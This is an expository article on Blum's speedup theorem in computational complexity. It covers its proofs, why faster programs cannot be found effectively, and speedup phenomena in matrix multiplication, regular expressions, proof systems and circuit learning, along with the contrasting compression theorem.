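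Suppose both computers have the same instructions, the fast one takes 10¹⁸ steps per second, the slow one takes one step per century, and f has exponential speedup. If p takes 2⁹⁸ steps on a large enough input, the fast computer needs about 10,000 years to run it. The rival program takes fewer than 98 steps on the same input, so the slow computer can run it in less than 9,800 years. If p takes 2²⁰⁰ steps, the fast computer needs about 5 × 10³⁴ years to run p, and the slow one needs less than 20,000 years to run the rival.

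The fast computer could also run q and would then be far ahead again. But there is also a program sufficiently faster than q that the slow computer can use it to overtake the fast one on still larger inputs. Better hardware always helps when the program stays the same, but for these functions it gives no lasting advantage over a slower machine that can run any program we choose. Hartmanis and Hopcroft add that this holds only for sufficiently large inputs, and that there is no effective way to find the slow computer's program.

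### Simpler proofs and a formal one

Blum's original proof uses the recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own text. The proof needs self-reference because the limits used to cancel programs must be high enough to cover the resources used by the checking program, and those resources depend on the limits. Hartmanis and Hopcroft avoid this circularity because tape can be reused.

Young (1973), in *Easy constructions in complexity theory*, gave a simpler proof that works for all measures. It defines a function's next value from the earlier values and the resources used to compute them. It needs no rule for deciding which program to contradict first, and it uses the recursion theorem only in straightforward ways.

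Young's proof also extends to operator speedup, a stronger result by Meyer and Fischer in which the required improvement can depend on the faster program's entire cost function, rather than only on its value at the current input. For example, van Emde Boas describes functions for which every program p has a faster program q such that cost(q, cost(q, x)) is at most cost(p, x) for almost all x. If cost(q, x) is 2ˣ, then cost(p, x) must be at least 2 to the power 2ˣ for almost all x.

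Van Emde Boas considered even Young's proof more complicated than necessary and proposed a shorter one. It starts with a single program whose number of steps, T(x), grows extremely fast, and uses T(x − i) as the limit for program i. On each input x, it takes all the uncancelled programs that finish within their limits and makes f(x) one more than the largest of their outputs, so f(x) differs from every one of them. The proof needs the recursion theorem only to obtain a suitable T.

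In *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework* (2015), Asperti removed this last use of the theorem. The limits can be any upper bound on the number of steps needed to compute f. Asperti therefore leaves them unspecified at first, works out how the number of steps depends on them, and then defines limits that are high enough.

Asperti checked this proof with the proof assistant Matita, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The checked theorem is slightly weaker than Blum's, because the faster program may give wrong answers on finitely many inputs and the speedup holds only up to a constant factor. The proof also assumes axioms about the computing resources that basic operations use, such as adding two numbers or simulating a program for a limited time. Asperti leaves the proof that a concrete machine satisfies these axioms to later work.

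In ordinary mathematics, this version easily leads to one without wrong answers, because a program can store the finitely many corrections in a lookup table. But Matita's logic is constructive, so a proof that something exists must show how to obtain it. Asperti could not find a constructive proof of the whole theorem.

Asperti's proof also covers primitive recursive functions, because it avoids the recursion theorem. A program can compute these functions using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Asperti proved that if r is primitive recursive, f can be primitive recursive too, so speedup does not require programs with unlimited loops. Meyer and Fischer had stated such a result for memory in 1972, but without a proof.

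### How common are such functions?

The function f in the proof is artificial, which leaves open whether functions with speedup are rare. Simple counting can't settle this, because infinitely many computable functions have r-speedup and infinitely many don't, but mathematicians have other ways to compare the sizes of infinite sets.

One of them, Baire category, is based on how functions begin. A set of functions is nowhere dense if we can extend every finite list of values to a longer list that no function in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is the union of a sequence of nowhere dense sets, and meagre sets count as small. For computable functions, the definitions also require that a program can find the longer lists.

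Calude and colleagues proved that the set of functions with r-speedup is not nowhere dense. This is mainly because, under suitable measures, changing finitely many values of a function does not affect its speedup, since its programs can store the changes. Every finite list of values is therefore the beginning of some function with r-speedup, so however many values of a function we have seen, we cannot rule out that it has no fastest program.

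But this alone does not make speedup typical, because the same argument applies to any set that is unaffected by finitely many changes. Calude and colleagues note that the set of problems solvable in polynomial time is one such set.

Their second result is stronger, but it concerns a weaker form of speedup, in which the rival program only has to be much faster on infinitely many inputs. They proved that the set of functions with this property is not meagre, whereas the set of functions that programs can compute within any fixed computable limit is meagre.

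Almost all computable yes-or-no functions, in the sense of Baire category, also have r-speedup for almost all inputs. The functions without it form a meagre set. *Effective category and measure in abstract complexity theory* (Calude and Zimand, 1995) also uses Baire category to derive stronger versions of operator speedup.

Effective measure is another way to compare sizes, and is closer to probability. A class of problems has effective measure 0, and so counts as negligible, if a single computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts on every problem in the class by predicting its answers one after another. Ambos-Spies and Kräling (2010), in *Quantitative aspects of speed-up and gap phenomena*, proved that the class of problems with r-speedup does not have effective measure 0, for any r. The same is true of the class of computable problems without r-speedup if r grows fast enough.

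## Can the faster programs be found?

Blum's theorem guarantees that a faster program exists but gives no method for producing one. In the construction of f, the proof supplies the whole text of the faster program except for one piece of information, which no program can supply in every case. A speedup is called effective if a program can produce the faster program from the slower one. In this section, q is r-faster than p if both compute the same function and r(cost(q, x)) < cost(p, x) for almost all x.

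### The missing number

The faster program for f saves memory by not simulating programs 1 to k from some input v onwards. This gives the right answers only if we cancel none of those programs on input v or later.

We can learn that a program gets cancelled by checking inputs until it happens, but we can't learn this way that it never will be. Suppose k is 3 and we have cancelled programs 1 and 3 by input one million, while program 2 has stayed over its limit. If program 2 always stays over its limit, any v above one million will do. But if we cancel it on input five billion, v has to be larger than that. Van Emde Boas reports that newcomers to the proof often overlook this and believe that speedup is effective.

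Storing less information does not make the faster program easier to find. Because the program may be slow on finitely many inputs, it can store v alone and compute the early answers by the slow method, but v is just as hard to find as the table. The program can even store only the number of programs from 1 to k that the construction will ever cancel. It then runs the full construction until it has cancelled that many, and skips the k simulations from then on.

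For k = 3, this number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so one of only four candidate programs is the right one. Van Emde Boas's version of f contradicts all the eligible programs on an input at once, which makes it easy to see what a wrong guess does. Suppose the true number is 2:

- With a guess of 0 or 1, the program starts skipping too early. It is fast but gives wrong answers on at most two inputs.
- With a guess of 2, it is always right and eventually fast.
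- With a guess of 3, it waits forever for another cancellation. It is always right but never becomes fast.

None of this proves that speedup is not effective, as van Emde Boas points out. There might be some other way to find v, or some other function whose faster programs are easier to find.

### A list that cannot exist

Blum's 1967 paper shows that, if r is large enough, no program can list programs for a function f so that every program for f has an r-faster one on the list. It was already known that no program can list all the programs for f and nothing else. Blum's result also rules out lists that omit most of these programs but contain enough fast ones.

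Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove this for memory. They suppose that such a list exists and build a new program from it, which works as follows on input n:

1. Mark off two cells of tape.
2. Generate as much of the list as fits in half of the marked cells.
3. Simulate the listed programs one after another in the remaining cells, and abandon any that needs more room.
4. If one of them gives an answer, output it. If none does, mark off two more cells and return to step 2.

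The answer is right because every program on the list computes f. To see how much memory the new program needs, suppose the seventh program on the list uses 1,000 cells on input n, and simulating it takes five times as many. Once the new program has marked off 10,000 cells, half of them are enough for this simulation. Generating the first seven entries of the list takes the same number of cells for every n, so the other half are enough for that if n is large. The new program therefore needs at most about 10,000 cells.

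If r(y) = 2ʸ, the seventh program would be r-faster than the new one only if 2¹⁰⁰⁰ were less than 10,000. The same reasoning applies to every other program on the list, with a different constant in place of 10. The new program computes f, but no program on the list is r-faster than it, which contradicts the assumption.

It follows that no program can compute a suitable v for every k. Such a program could write out the faster programs for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, producing the kind of list that cannot exist. Any larger v also works, so no program can compute even an upper limit for v.

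### From lists to procedures

Blum concluded in 1967 that no procedure could turn every program for f into an r-faster one. This does follow for the function f that Hartmanis and Hopcroft constructed. If such a procedure existed, we could apply it repeatedly, starting with the obvious program for f, which needs at most h(n) cells for almost all n. Because h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1, the first improvement brings this down to at most h(n − 1) cells, the second to at most h(n − 2), and so on. Program i, if it computes f, needs at least h(n − i) cells, so after i + 1 improvements we have an r-faster program. Repeating the procedure would therefore produce the impossible list.

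The conclusion does not follow for every function, and van Emde Boas reports that Blum later admitted the mistake. Repeated improvement guarantees an r-faster program for each program on the list, but the 1967 result concerns lists that contain an r-faster program for every program that computes the function.

Some functions have such large speedups that one of the two conditions can hold without the other. Suppose we start from a program p, and some program q is so fast that r applied x times to cost(q, x) is still less than cost(p, x). Ten improvements guarantee only that r applied ten times to the new program's cost is less than cost(p, x). However often we repeat the procedure, q may still be faster than every program we have produced.

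The mistaken inference has persisted in teaching. In the lecture slides *Blum Complexity*, Grontas (2011) gives the result about lists as the reason no procedure can find the faster programs.

Blum (1971), in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms*, proved that if r is large enough, then for any computable function f, no procedure turns every program for f into an r-faster program for f. The theorem rules out even a procedure that works only for f and runs forever on programs for other functions.

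A simple argument almost proves this, but it has a gap. Suppose the procedure exists, and write a program e that applies the procedure to e's own text and then runs the result. If e computes f, then e is almost as fast as its own r-faster version, which is impossible for large r. The gap is that the procedure only has to work on programs for f, and e may not be one of them.

A complete proof takes more work. Blum proved the result for Turing machines and then extended it to other measures. Claus-Peter Schnorr later found a proof that covers all measures directly. It uses Smullyan's double recursion theorem, which lets two programs refer to each other's texts.

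The condition that r is large matters because small speedups can be effective. The linear speedup theorem gives a recipe for writing out the alphabet and rules of a faster version of any Turing machine, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft note that these machines also have an effective linear speedup for memory.

### Length against speed

In the conference version of the same paper, Blum (1969) states that an effective procedure can find a faster program if we know a limit on the length of some program that is faster on all inputs.

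Such a procedure could work as follows. Only finitely many programs are within the length limit, and at least one of them, q, is correct and r-faster than the given program p on every input. The new program runs all these candidates alongside p. If they all finish before p and give the same answer, that answer must be right, because q is among them. Otherwise, the new program waits for p and uses its answer.

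The new program also spends a little time rechecking earlier inputs, and drops any candidate that was wrong or was not r-faster than p. It never drops q, so with ten candidates it can drop at most nine, and it eventually stops dropping them. After that, once the rechecking is also quick enough to repeat on each input, all the remaining candidates are correct and fast. Running them side by side slows the program by only a constant factor, and we can compensate by starting with a slightly larger r.

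This fails if q is slow on a few inputs, because the new program would then drop q. But if we knew that q was slow on at most 100 inputs, we could drop each candidate only after its 101st slow input. So we could find an r-faster program if we knew limits on both the length of q and the number of its slow inputs.

Schnorr proved, as van Emde Boas states the theorem, that if r is large enough and f has r-speedup, no computable function gives, for every program for f, a number that limits both the length of some r-faster program and the number of inputs on which that program fails to be r-faster. This follows from Blum's theorem that no procedure can find, for every program for f, a faster one.

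One of the limits may still be computable. If the faster program for our f stores only the number of cancellations, we can compute a limit on its length, but we cannot predict how many early inputs it will be slow on. A program that instead stores a full table of early answers is fast on practically all inputs, but we cannot predict how long the table has to be. Van Emde Boas considers a program useless in practice if it becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

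For some functions, no computable function bounds even the length of the faster programs. The known proof relies on operator speedup, which Meyer and Fischer (1972) introduced in *Computational speed-up by effective operators*. An effective operator is a procedure that turns one function into another, computing each value of the second from only finitely many values of the first. One example turns g into the function whose value at x is g(0) + g(1) + … + g(x + 1).

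Their theorem holds for every effective operator that always produces a function defined on every input. With the example above, it gives a function f such that, for every program p that computes f, another program q also computes f and, for almost all x, uses less on all the inputs from 0 to x + 1 together than p uses on x alone.

Helm and Young (1971), in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, used a function with a speedup of this kind to answer a question Blum had raised. Every program p for the function has a rival that, for almost all x, takes no more steps on input x + 1 than p takes on input x. Even for this modest speedup, no computable function of p bounds the length of the shortest suitable rival. For example, a bound of 2ᴸ bits for programs of L bits fails for at least one program, whose suitable rivals are all longer. Every other computable bound also fails.

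Robert Constable and Juris Hartmanis had tried to prove this for ordinary r-speedup, but van Emde Boas thought that their proof was incomplete.

### Faster programs with a few wrong answers

Faster programs become much easier to find if they may give wrong answers on finitely many inputs. Blum called such a program a pseudo-speedup. He proved that if r is large enough and every program for f has an r-faster pseudo-speedup, then a single procedure can turn any program for f into one. The resulting program uses part of its running time to search for a more efficient program. By the time it finds one, it has given only finitely many wrong answers.

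For van Emde Boas's version of f, no search is necessary. We can leave out the simulations of programs 1 to k starting with the first input, without knowing v. The resulting program misses at most k cancellations and so gives at most k wrong answers. Leaving out another program allows roughly another r-fold improvement and adds at most one error.

A lookup table could correct these errors, and for k = 3 it would need at most three entries. But to fill it in, we would have to know on which inputs the missed cancellations happen and that there are no more to come, which is the same information we lacked before.

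Blum's theorem also explains why Asperti found no constructive proof of the full speedup theorem. Such a proof would contain a procedure for finding the faster programs, and no such procedure exists for large r.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Blum's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program for f, but a person or a machine could still write down any particular faster program, because each one is a finite text. In the example with four candidates, someone who picks one at random has a one in four chance of being right.

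We can also prove that a guess is right in some cases, but we have no method that settles every case. For example, if the rules of program 2 make it move along the tape forever on every input, we know that we will never cancel it.

The difference matters for a self-modifying agent, a program that chooses its own actions and can rewrite its own code. The results limit such an agent only when it works on functions with large speedups. They don't prevent it from replacing insertion sort with merge sort or applying the recipe for linear speedup.

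Suppose an agent has to compute Hartmanis and Hopcroft's f and starts with the obvious program. It makes no random choices, receives no outside information, and switches only to programs that compute f. A program could then simulate the agent and list, in order, every program the agent uses. If the agent could keep making r-fold improvements forever, this would again be the impossible list. So however cleverly the agent searches, it can make only finitely many such improvements, even though a faster program always exists.

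One example is an agent that demands a proof before each change, in a fixed formal system that proves only true statements. In a thesis on complexity within formal systems, Akerlind points out that before we can use a new algorithm for a function, we must prove it equivalent to the algorithm that defines the function. Akerlind found that much less can be proved than is true for many natural questions about the complexity of algorithms.

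An agent that tolerates some errors can do better. For k = 3, it can use the number of cancellations it has seen as its guess while it keeps checking further inputs. Each time it sees another cancellation, it raises the guess and rewrites its code. It does this at most three times, and after the last correction its program is correct and eventually fast. But unless it has seen all three programs cancelled, it can never be sure that it has made its last correction.

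A small amount of outside information can also get an agent past the limit. For k = 1,000, the number of cancellations is between 0 and 1,000, which fits in ten bits. An agent given the right number could write a correct program for f that needs at most h(n − 1,000) cells for almost all n, about a thousand r-fold improvements on the obvious program.

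## Do useful problems lack a fastest program?

Hartmanis and Hopcroft built their function f to differ from every function that a fast program computes, and it has no other use. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, reports a widespread but unproven belief that no natural problem has a speedup like the one in Blum's theorem. Van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that a set with such a speedup could encode an interesting mathematical theory, but knew of no result showing this.

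Weaker speedups do occur in problems that people study for their own sake. Mathematicians have proved some of them, while others depend on conjectures.

### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers. The usual method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so we can apply his method again to each of the seven products. For n = 1,024, halving the width of the matrices ten times leaves single numbers. Strassen's method then takes 7¹⁰ multiplications, or about 282 million, while the usual method takes 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

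Other identities work the same way. If an identity multiplies two v × v tables of blocks using r block products, applying it repeatedly multiplies n × n matrices in a number of operations proportional to n^e, where e = log r / log v. For Strassen's identity, e is about 2.81.

*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, as the infimum of the exponents that algorithms can achieve. The infimum of a set of numbers is the largest number that none of them falls below, and it need not belong to the set. For example, the infimum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is 0.

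Coppersmith and Winograd (1982), in *On the Asymptotic Complexity of Matrix Multiplication*, proved that for every identity of Strassen's type there is another with a smaller exponent, so no single identity achieves the exponent ω. This speedup applies to a very useful problem, although each improvement may be tiny.

The value of ω was unknown until late 2026. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. OpenAI proved an upper bound of 9/4 in October and a matching lower bound on 24 November, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) notes that many researchers had expected ω to be 2. OpenAI also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Go Check Yourself rebuilt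 that version and confirmed it with two separate checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructs explicit identities that approach this limit. For each whole number c from 2 upwards, he obtains exponents as close as we like to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

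For c = 10 this is about 2.367, which is below the August record. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and for c = 1,000 about 2.251. The values approach 9/4 without reaching it, as Coppersmith and Winograd's theorem requires. The theorem also implies that no identity can multiply 16 × 16 tables of blocks with 512 products, since 16 to the power 9/4 is 512. Four rounds of Strassen's identity use 2,401 products.

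Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. A smaller exponent is therefore no help for matrices of any practical size.

### No best identity, but perhaps a best algorithm

There can still be a best algorithm when there is no best identity, because an algorithm can use different identities for different sizes. Suppose identity number k takes at most C(k) · n^(9/4 + 1/k) operations. Once n is large enough that n^(1/k) is greater than C(k), this is at most n^(9/4 + 2/k) operations. A program that waits until that point to use each identity, and moves on to larger k as n grows, eventually becomes faster than any program that always uses the same identity.

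The lower bound limits further improvement. According to Maier, OpenAI's paper proves that for every n ≥ 2, multiplying n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For n = 1,024, that is about three million. The Lean proof covers the exponent but not this bound for each n. Either result rules out a speedup like Blum's here, because once a program takes n^(9/4 + 2/k) operations with k growing, no other program can be faster by a factor of n^c for any fixed c > 0.

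These bounds do not settle whether some algorithm needs only a fixed multiple of n^(9/4) operations, or whether slight improvements, such as ever smaller logarithmic factors, could continue forever. Monroe (2011), in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*, reports that some researchers suspected that every algorithm for multiplying matrices or whole numbers can be slightly improved, partly because so many have been found, about 18 for matrices and 13 for whole numbers. This remains a conjecture, and a long series of improvements is weak evidence for it, since each new algorithm could also be a step towards a best one.

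The lower bound also applies only to programs that use fixed formulas to add, subtract, multiply and divide the entries, so it does not cover programs that work on the entries' binary digits.

### Much faster on infinitely many inputs

Blum's theorem requires the rival program to be faster on almost all inputs. If it only has to be much faster on infinitely many inputs, we can prove large speedups for problems that people care about.

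One such problem concerns regular expressions, which describe sets of strings briefly. The expression (a ∪ b)\* describes all strings of the letters a and b, because ∪ means "or" and the star means "repeated any number of times". Some versions also allow squaring, so that a² means aa and (a²)² means aaaa. With thirty nested squarings, a short expression can describe a string of about a billion letters.

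The problem is to decide whether a given expression fails to match at least one string over its alphabet. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved that this takes memory that grows exponentially with the length of the expression. Van Emde Boas explains that their method also proves that, for every program that solves the problem, there is an infinite family of expressions on which that program uses exponential memory while another correct program needs only logarithmic memory, not counting the input. Blum called such an improvement a levelling.

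The proof begins with an artificial set A. Its members have the form x#w, where x is the text of a program and w is any string. Let n be the length of x#w and |x| the length of x. We put x#w in A if program x, when run on the whole text x#w, does not accept within a limit of 2ⁿ/|x| cells. A program can decide A with about 2ⁿ cells by simulating x up to this limit.

Now suppose that program y decides A, and run it on a text of the form y#w:

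- If y accepted within the limit, y#w would not be in A, so y would be wrong.
- If y stayed within the limit and did not accept, y#w would be in A, so y would again be wrong.
- So y exceeds the limit, which puts y#w in A, and y must accept it.

Every text that begins with y# is therefore in A, but y uses an enormous amount of memory to accept each one. A better program first checks whether the text begins with y#, accepts at once if it does, and otherwise runs y.

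The better program has its own text, z, and wastes memory in the same way on every input that begins with z#. We can improve it by the same method and repeat this without end. Unlike the speedups in Blum's theorem, these improvements are effective, because we can write down each new program directly from the old one.

Stockmeyer carried the result over to regular expressions by translating each text x#w into an expression that describes every string except the records of computations showing that x#w is in A. The expression therefore misses a string exactly when x#w is in A. Suppose a program D solves the problem for expressions. Translating a text and then running D gives a program for A, whose text we call y. This combined program uses exponential memory on every y#w. The translation needs only logarithmic memory, so D must use the rest. A better program first checks whether the expression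 is a translation of some y#w, which takes little memory, and accepts if it is.

The result also applies to time, because a program needs at least about m steps to visit m memory cells, while a check that uses logarithmic memory takes only polynomial time. Van Emde Boas notes that similar results hold for other decidable theories, including Presburger arithmetic, the theory of adding whole numbers. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin had proved that deciding whether its statements are true takes doubly exponential time.

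So no program for regular expressions with squaring is best on every input, even if we ignore polynomial factors. Each improved program does better only on a family of easily recognised expressions that all have the same answer. It still needs exponential memory on infinitely many other expressions, so its worst case remains exponential.

### Storing one hard case

Monroe looked for a similar speedup in an easier problem, starting from the halting problem. No program can accept exactly the pairs of a machine N and an input x for which N never halts on x. If a program M accepts only such pairs, it must miss at least one, so we can always improve M by storing a missing pair and accepting it directly.

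Monroe's version adds a time limit and uses nondeterministic machines, which may have a choice at each step. Given a machine N, an input x and a number t, the task is to recognise that no series of choices leads N to accept x within t steps. With two choices at every step, a brute-force search for t = 100 may have to check 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) series of choices. The number t is written as t marks, so polynomial time here means polynomial in t as well as in the lengths of N and x.

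Monroe's condition is that for every program M for this task, there is a machine N′ and an input x′ that N′ never accepts, but the time M takes to recognise that N′ does not accept x′ within t steps grows faster than every polynomial in t.

If the condition holds, there is a better program M′ that stores N′ and x′. It accepts immediately when given this pair with any t, and otherwise runs M. Its answers are right because N′ never accepts x′. One stored fact therefore covers infinitely many inputs, which an ordinary lookup table could not do. But the condition also applies to M′, so M′ has another hard pair. However many pairs a program stores, another program can store one more and be faster on infinitely many inputs, by more than any polynomial.

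Knowing that a hard pair exists does not give us a way to find it. We would have to know that N′ never accepts x′, and no program can determine this in every case.

Conversely, if the condition fails, some program is best up to a polynomial. Suppose a program M\* handles in polynomial time every pair that never accepts, where the polynomial may depend on the pair. On an input of length n, the best program runs the first n programs in a list side by side, with an increasing time limit τ. The first in the list is a brute-force program that is always correct. When one of the others accepts, the best program checks that program's reliability by testing whether it wrongly accepts any input of length up to τ within τ steps.

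A nondeterministic machine can search for such a mistake by guessing it and verifying it, so checking a program's reliability is another case of deciding whether a machine accepts within a certain time. If the program never makes a mistake, M\* can confirm this up to any τ in polynomial time. The best program is therefore at most polynomially slower than any correct program on the list, except on finitely many inputs that are too short for that program to be included.

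Nobody has proved Monroe's condition, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that programs can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which a program can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. If P and NP were equal, some program could do Monroe's task in polynomial time, and no pair would be hard for that program.

Monroe's condition fails exactly when some program solves the task in time t^g, where g is a function of the lengths of N and x and need not be computable. Yijia Chen and Jörg Flum showed that, under certain assumptions in complexity theory, no program does this with a computable g.

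### Is there a best proof system?

A tautology is a logical formula that is true whatever the truth values of its variables, such as "p or not p". A truth table can confirm that a formula is a tautology, but a formula with 100 variables needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Proofs can be much shorter. *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024), by Fabian Egidy and Christian Glaßer, defines a proof system for tautologies in the standard way, as a polynomial-time function whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. Each input is a proof of the tautology that the function outputs.

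A proof system is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. It is p-optimal if a program can also translate any other system's proofs into its own in polynomial time. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák asked in 1989 whether such systems exist for tautologies.

Monroe's condition holds exactly when tautologies have no p-optimal proof system. This equivalence relies on results by Krajíček and Pudlák and by Chen and Flum. Krajíček and Pudlák proved that a p-optimal system exists if and only if some program for recognising tautologies, a central problem in logic, is at most polynomially slower than every other such program on tautologies. The program may run forever on other formulas. Monroe's condition therefore holds exactly when no program for recognising tautologies is nearly fastest in this sense. This doesn't conflict with Levin's search method,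 which is nearly optimal for finding solutions that a program can check.

The question was still open in late 2026. Egidy (2026), in *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems*, explains why it is hard to settle in either direction. The argument uses oracles, imaginary devices that answer a chosen set of questions in one step. Many proofs in complexity theory remain valid if we give every program the same oracle. Egidy and Glaßer constructed an oracle with which tautologies have no optimal proof system, and Egidy constructed another with which they have a p-optimal one. With both oracles, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with P and NP, is infinite. So even if we assume the hierarchy is infinite, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no proof that works with every oracle can settle the question.

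Jochen Messner proved that much harder problems have no p-optimal proof system. His theorem covers every problem at least as hard as all problems solvable in time 2^(cn) for some constant c. Regular expressions with squaring are an example, because every problem solvable in exponential memory translates into them. Egidy notes that nobody knows of a problem outside P that has a p-optimal proof system.

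*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (Monroe, 2026) uses Busy Beaver numbers to restate the conjecture that there is no optimal proof system for tautologies, but does not prove it. The Busy Beaver number BB(k) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with k states can take. No program can compute BB(k) for every k, and a large enough value would settle whether many theories contain a contradiction. Monroe proved that the conjecture is true if and only if large Busy Beaver values always add something that a sound theory cannot replace with short proofs. More exactly, every sound theory that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a program can check in polynomial time must lack certain proofs for all large enough k. These are proofs, of length polynomial in n, that a fixed weak theory with the value of BB(k) added has no proof of a contradiction of length n or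 less.

### Shorter proofs from new axioms

Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that adding an axiom to a theory can greatly shorten proofs of statements the theory could already prove. This resembles Blum's speedup, with theories in place of programs and the length of the shortest proof in place of running time. But van Emde Boas, following an investigation by Michael Arbib, explains that the shortening of proofs has a simpler cause.

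Let T be a theory and let a be a statement that T can neither prove nor disprove. Adding a as an axiom gives a stronger theory, T + a. Assume that no program can decide which statements follow from T together with the negation of a. Then for any computable function r, infinitely many theorems of T have a proof in T + a of some length n but no proof in T of length r(n) or less.

To see why, suppose this were false for r(y) = 2ʸ. If a theorem of T had a 50-symbol proof in T + a, it would also have a proof in T of at most 2⁵⁰ symbols, with finitely many exceptions. A program could then go through the proofs in T + a and, for each proof of length L, check all the proofs in T of up to 2ᴸ symbols. If none of them proved the same statement, T could not prove it at all. With corrections for the exceptions, the program would list exactly the statements that T + a proves and T does not.

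No such list can exist. T + a proves "a or b" for every statement b, because a is an axiom. T alone proves "a or b" exactly when b follows from T and the negation of a. The list would therefore include "a or b" exactly when b does not follow from them. A program can also list every b that does follow, by generating all proofs. By checking both lists, it could decide whether any given b follows, which contradicts the assumption.

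In Blum's theorem, the faster program computes the same function as the slower one. But Gödel's stronger theory proves statements that the original theory could not, and this alone forces some proofs in the original theory to be much longer. Van Emde Boas finds a closer parallel to Blum's speedup in theories that prove exactly the same statements. For most of the usual undecidable theories, including arithmetic, a new way of proving the same theorems can shorten the proofs of infinitely many of them.

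### A small improvement that leads to a large one

A different kind of speedup occurs in machine learning theory. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (Oliveira and Santhanam, 2016) studies programs that try to learn an unknown yes-or-no function of n bits, which is computed by a small circuit (a network of logic gates). The learner can look up the function's value on inputs it chooses, and must then produce a function that agrees with the unknown one on most inputs.

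A learner can do slightly better than chance by brute force. It queries a fraction 1/n of the 2ⁿ inputs, stores the answers, and predicts a single value for all the other inputs. Oliveira and Santhanam call a learner non-trivial if it achieves a similar small advantage but takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps, by a factor that grows faster than every polynomial in n.

Their speedup lemma applies to many types of circuit, including general circuits. If there is a non-trivial learner for circuits of polynomial size, then for every ε > 0 there is a learner that reaches high accuracy in time proportional to 2^(n^ε). For example, suppose n is 10,000 and the first learner saves a factor of n^(log₂ n), or about 2¹⁷⁷. The first learner then takes about 2⁹⁸²³ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. With ε = 1/2, the second learner takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constant factors.

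The proof uses the unknown function f to generate many functions of only m bits, where m is a small power of n. Small circuits can compute these functions, so the non-trivial learner can learn them. It cannot learn random functions of m bits, because it gets too few of their values to predict the rest. We can therefore distinguish the generated functions from random ones in fewer than 2ᵐ steps. By construction, any program that can do this also helps us find a close approximation to f, in time exponential in m rather than n.

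The lemma is proved, but it gives a faster learner only if a non-trivial one exists. At the time, researchers knew of non-trivial learners for only a few restricted types of circuit. The lemma also gives one large improvement rather than an endless series.

The lemma can also show that improvement is impossible. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no program can learn polynomial-size circuits made of a fixed number of layers of threshold gates in time 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. If the assumptions hold, the lemma implies that these circuits have no non-trivial learner, so brute force is close to the best possible method.

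## Which problems do have a nearly best program?

Blum's 1967 paper also contains the compression theorem, which contrasts with the speedup theorem. It shows that some functions have a program that no other program beats by much, and that we can find such functions at any level of difficulty.

To make "by much" precise, van Emde Boas uses a function R as an allowance for overhead. A program p for f is R-optimal if, for every program q for f,

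cost(p, x) ≤ R(cost(q, x)) for almost all x.

On Turing machines, R must at least allow for constant factors, because of linear speedup. If R grows faster than every constant multiple of its input, van Emde Boas counts as R-optimal a program that sorts N numbers in time proportional to N log N. The program is R-optimal in the worst case for each N, but not on every list, as the comparison with insertion sort showed.

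### Giving every program the same limit

We can prove the compression theorem for memory by changing one detail of Hartmanis and Hopcroft's function f. We give every program the same limit, T(n), instead of giving program i the limit h(n − i). Here T is a function that grows fast but is easy to compute, such as 2ⁿ. On input n, we again contradict and cancel the first uncancelled program among programs 1 to n − 1 that stays within the limit.

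By the same argument as for f, every program for the new function uses more than T(n) cells for almost all n. The obvious program can reuse its tape for each simulation, and each simulated cell takes up fewer than n real ones, so about n · T(n) cells are enough. For T(n) = 2ⁿ and n = 100, the lower bound is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cells and the upper bound about 1.3 × 10³². Another program can therefore reduce the number of cells by at most a factor of about n, while an exponential speedup would reduce 2ⁿ cells to n.

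The faster programs for f leave out the simulations of programs 1 to k. Doing that doesn't help here, because program k + 1 has the same limit as program 1.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft extend the result to every complexity measure. Each measure has a computable function h such that, for every large enough running time, some function has a program with that running time but no program that is h-faster. So if r is larger than h, some functions have r-speedup and others do not.

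The overhead depends on how much extra time or memory a machine needs to simulate other programs and stop them at the limit. A machine with several tapes can run a clock on separate tapes without taking extra steps, but it needs about t log t steps to simulate t steps of a machine with more tapes. On a single tape, simulation adds little overhead, but moving the clock along with the head multiplies the number of steps by a logarithmic factor. For memory, stopping at the limit adds no overhead, and simulation adds only a constant factor. Hartmanis and Hopcroft therefore show that a machine with several tapes can recognise some set of strings in 2ⁿ steps on strings of length n, while no such machine can do it in 2ⁿ/n² steps for all large n.

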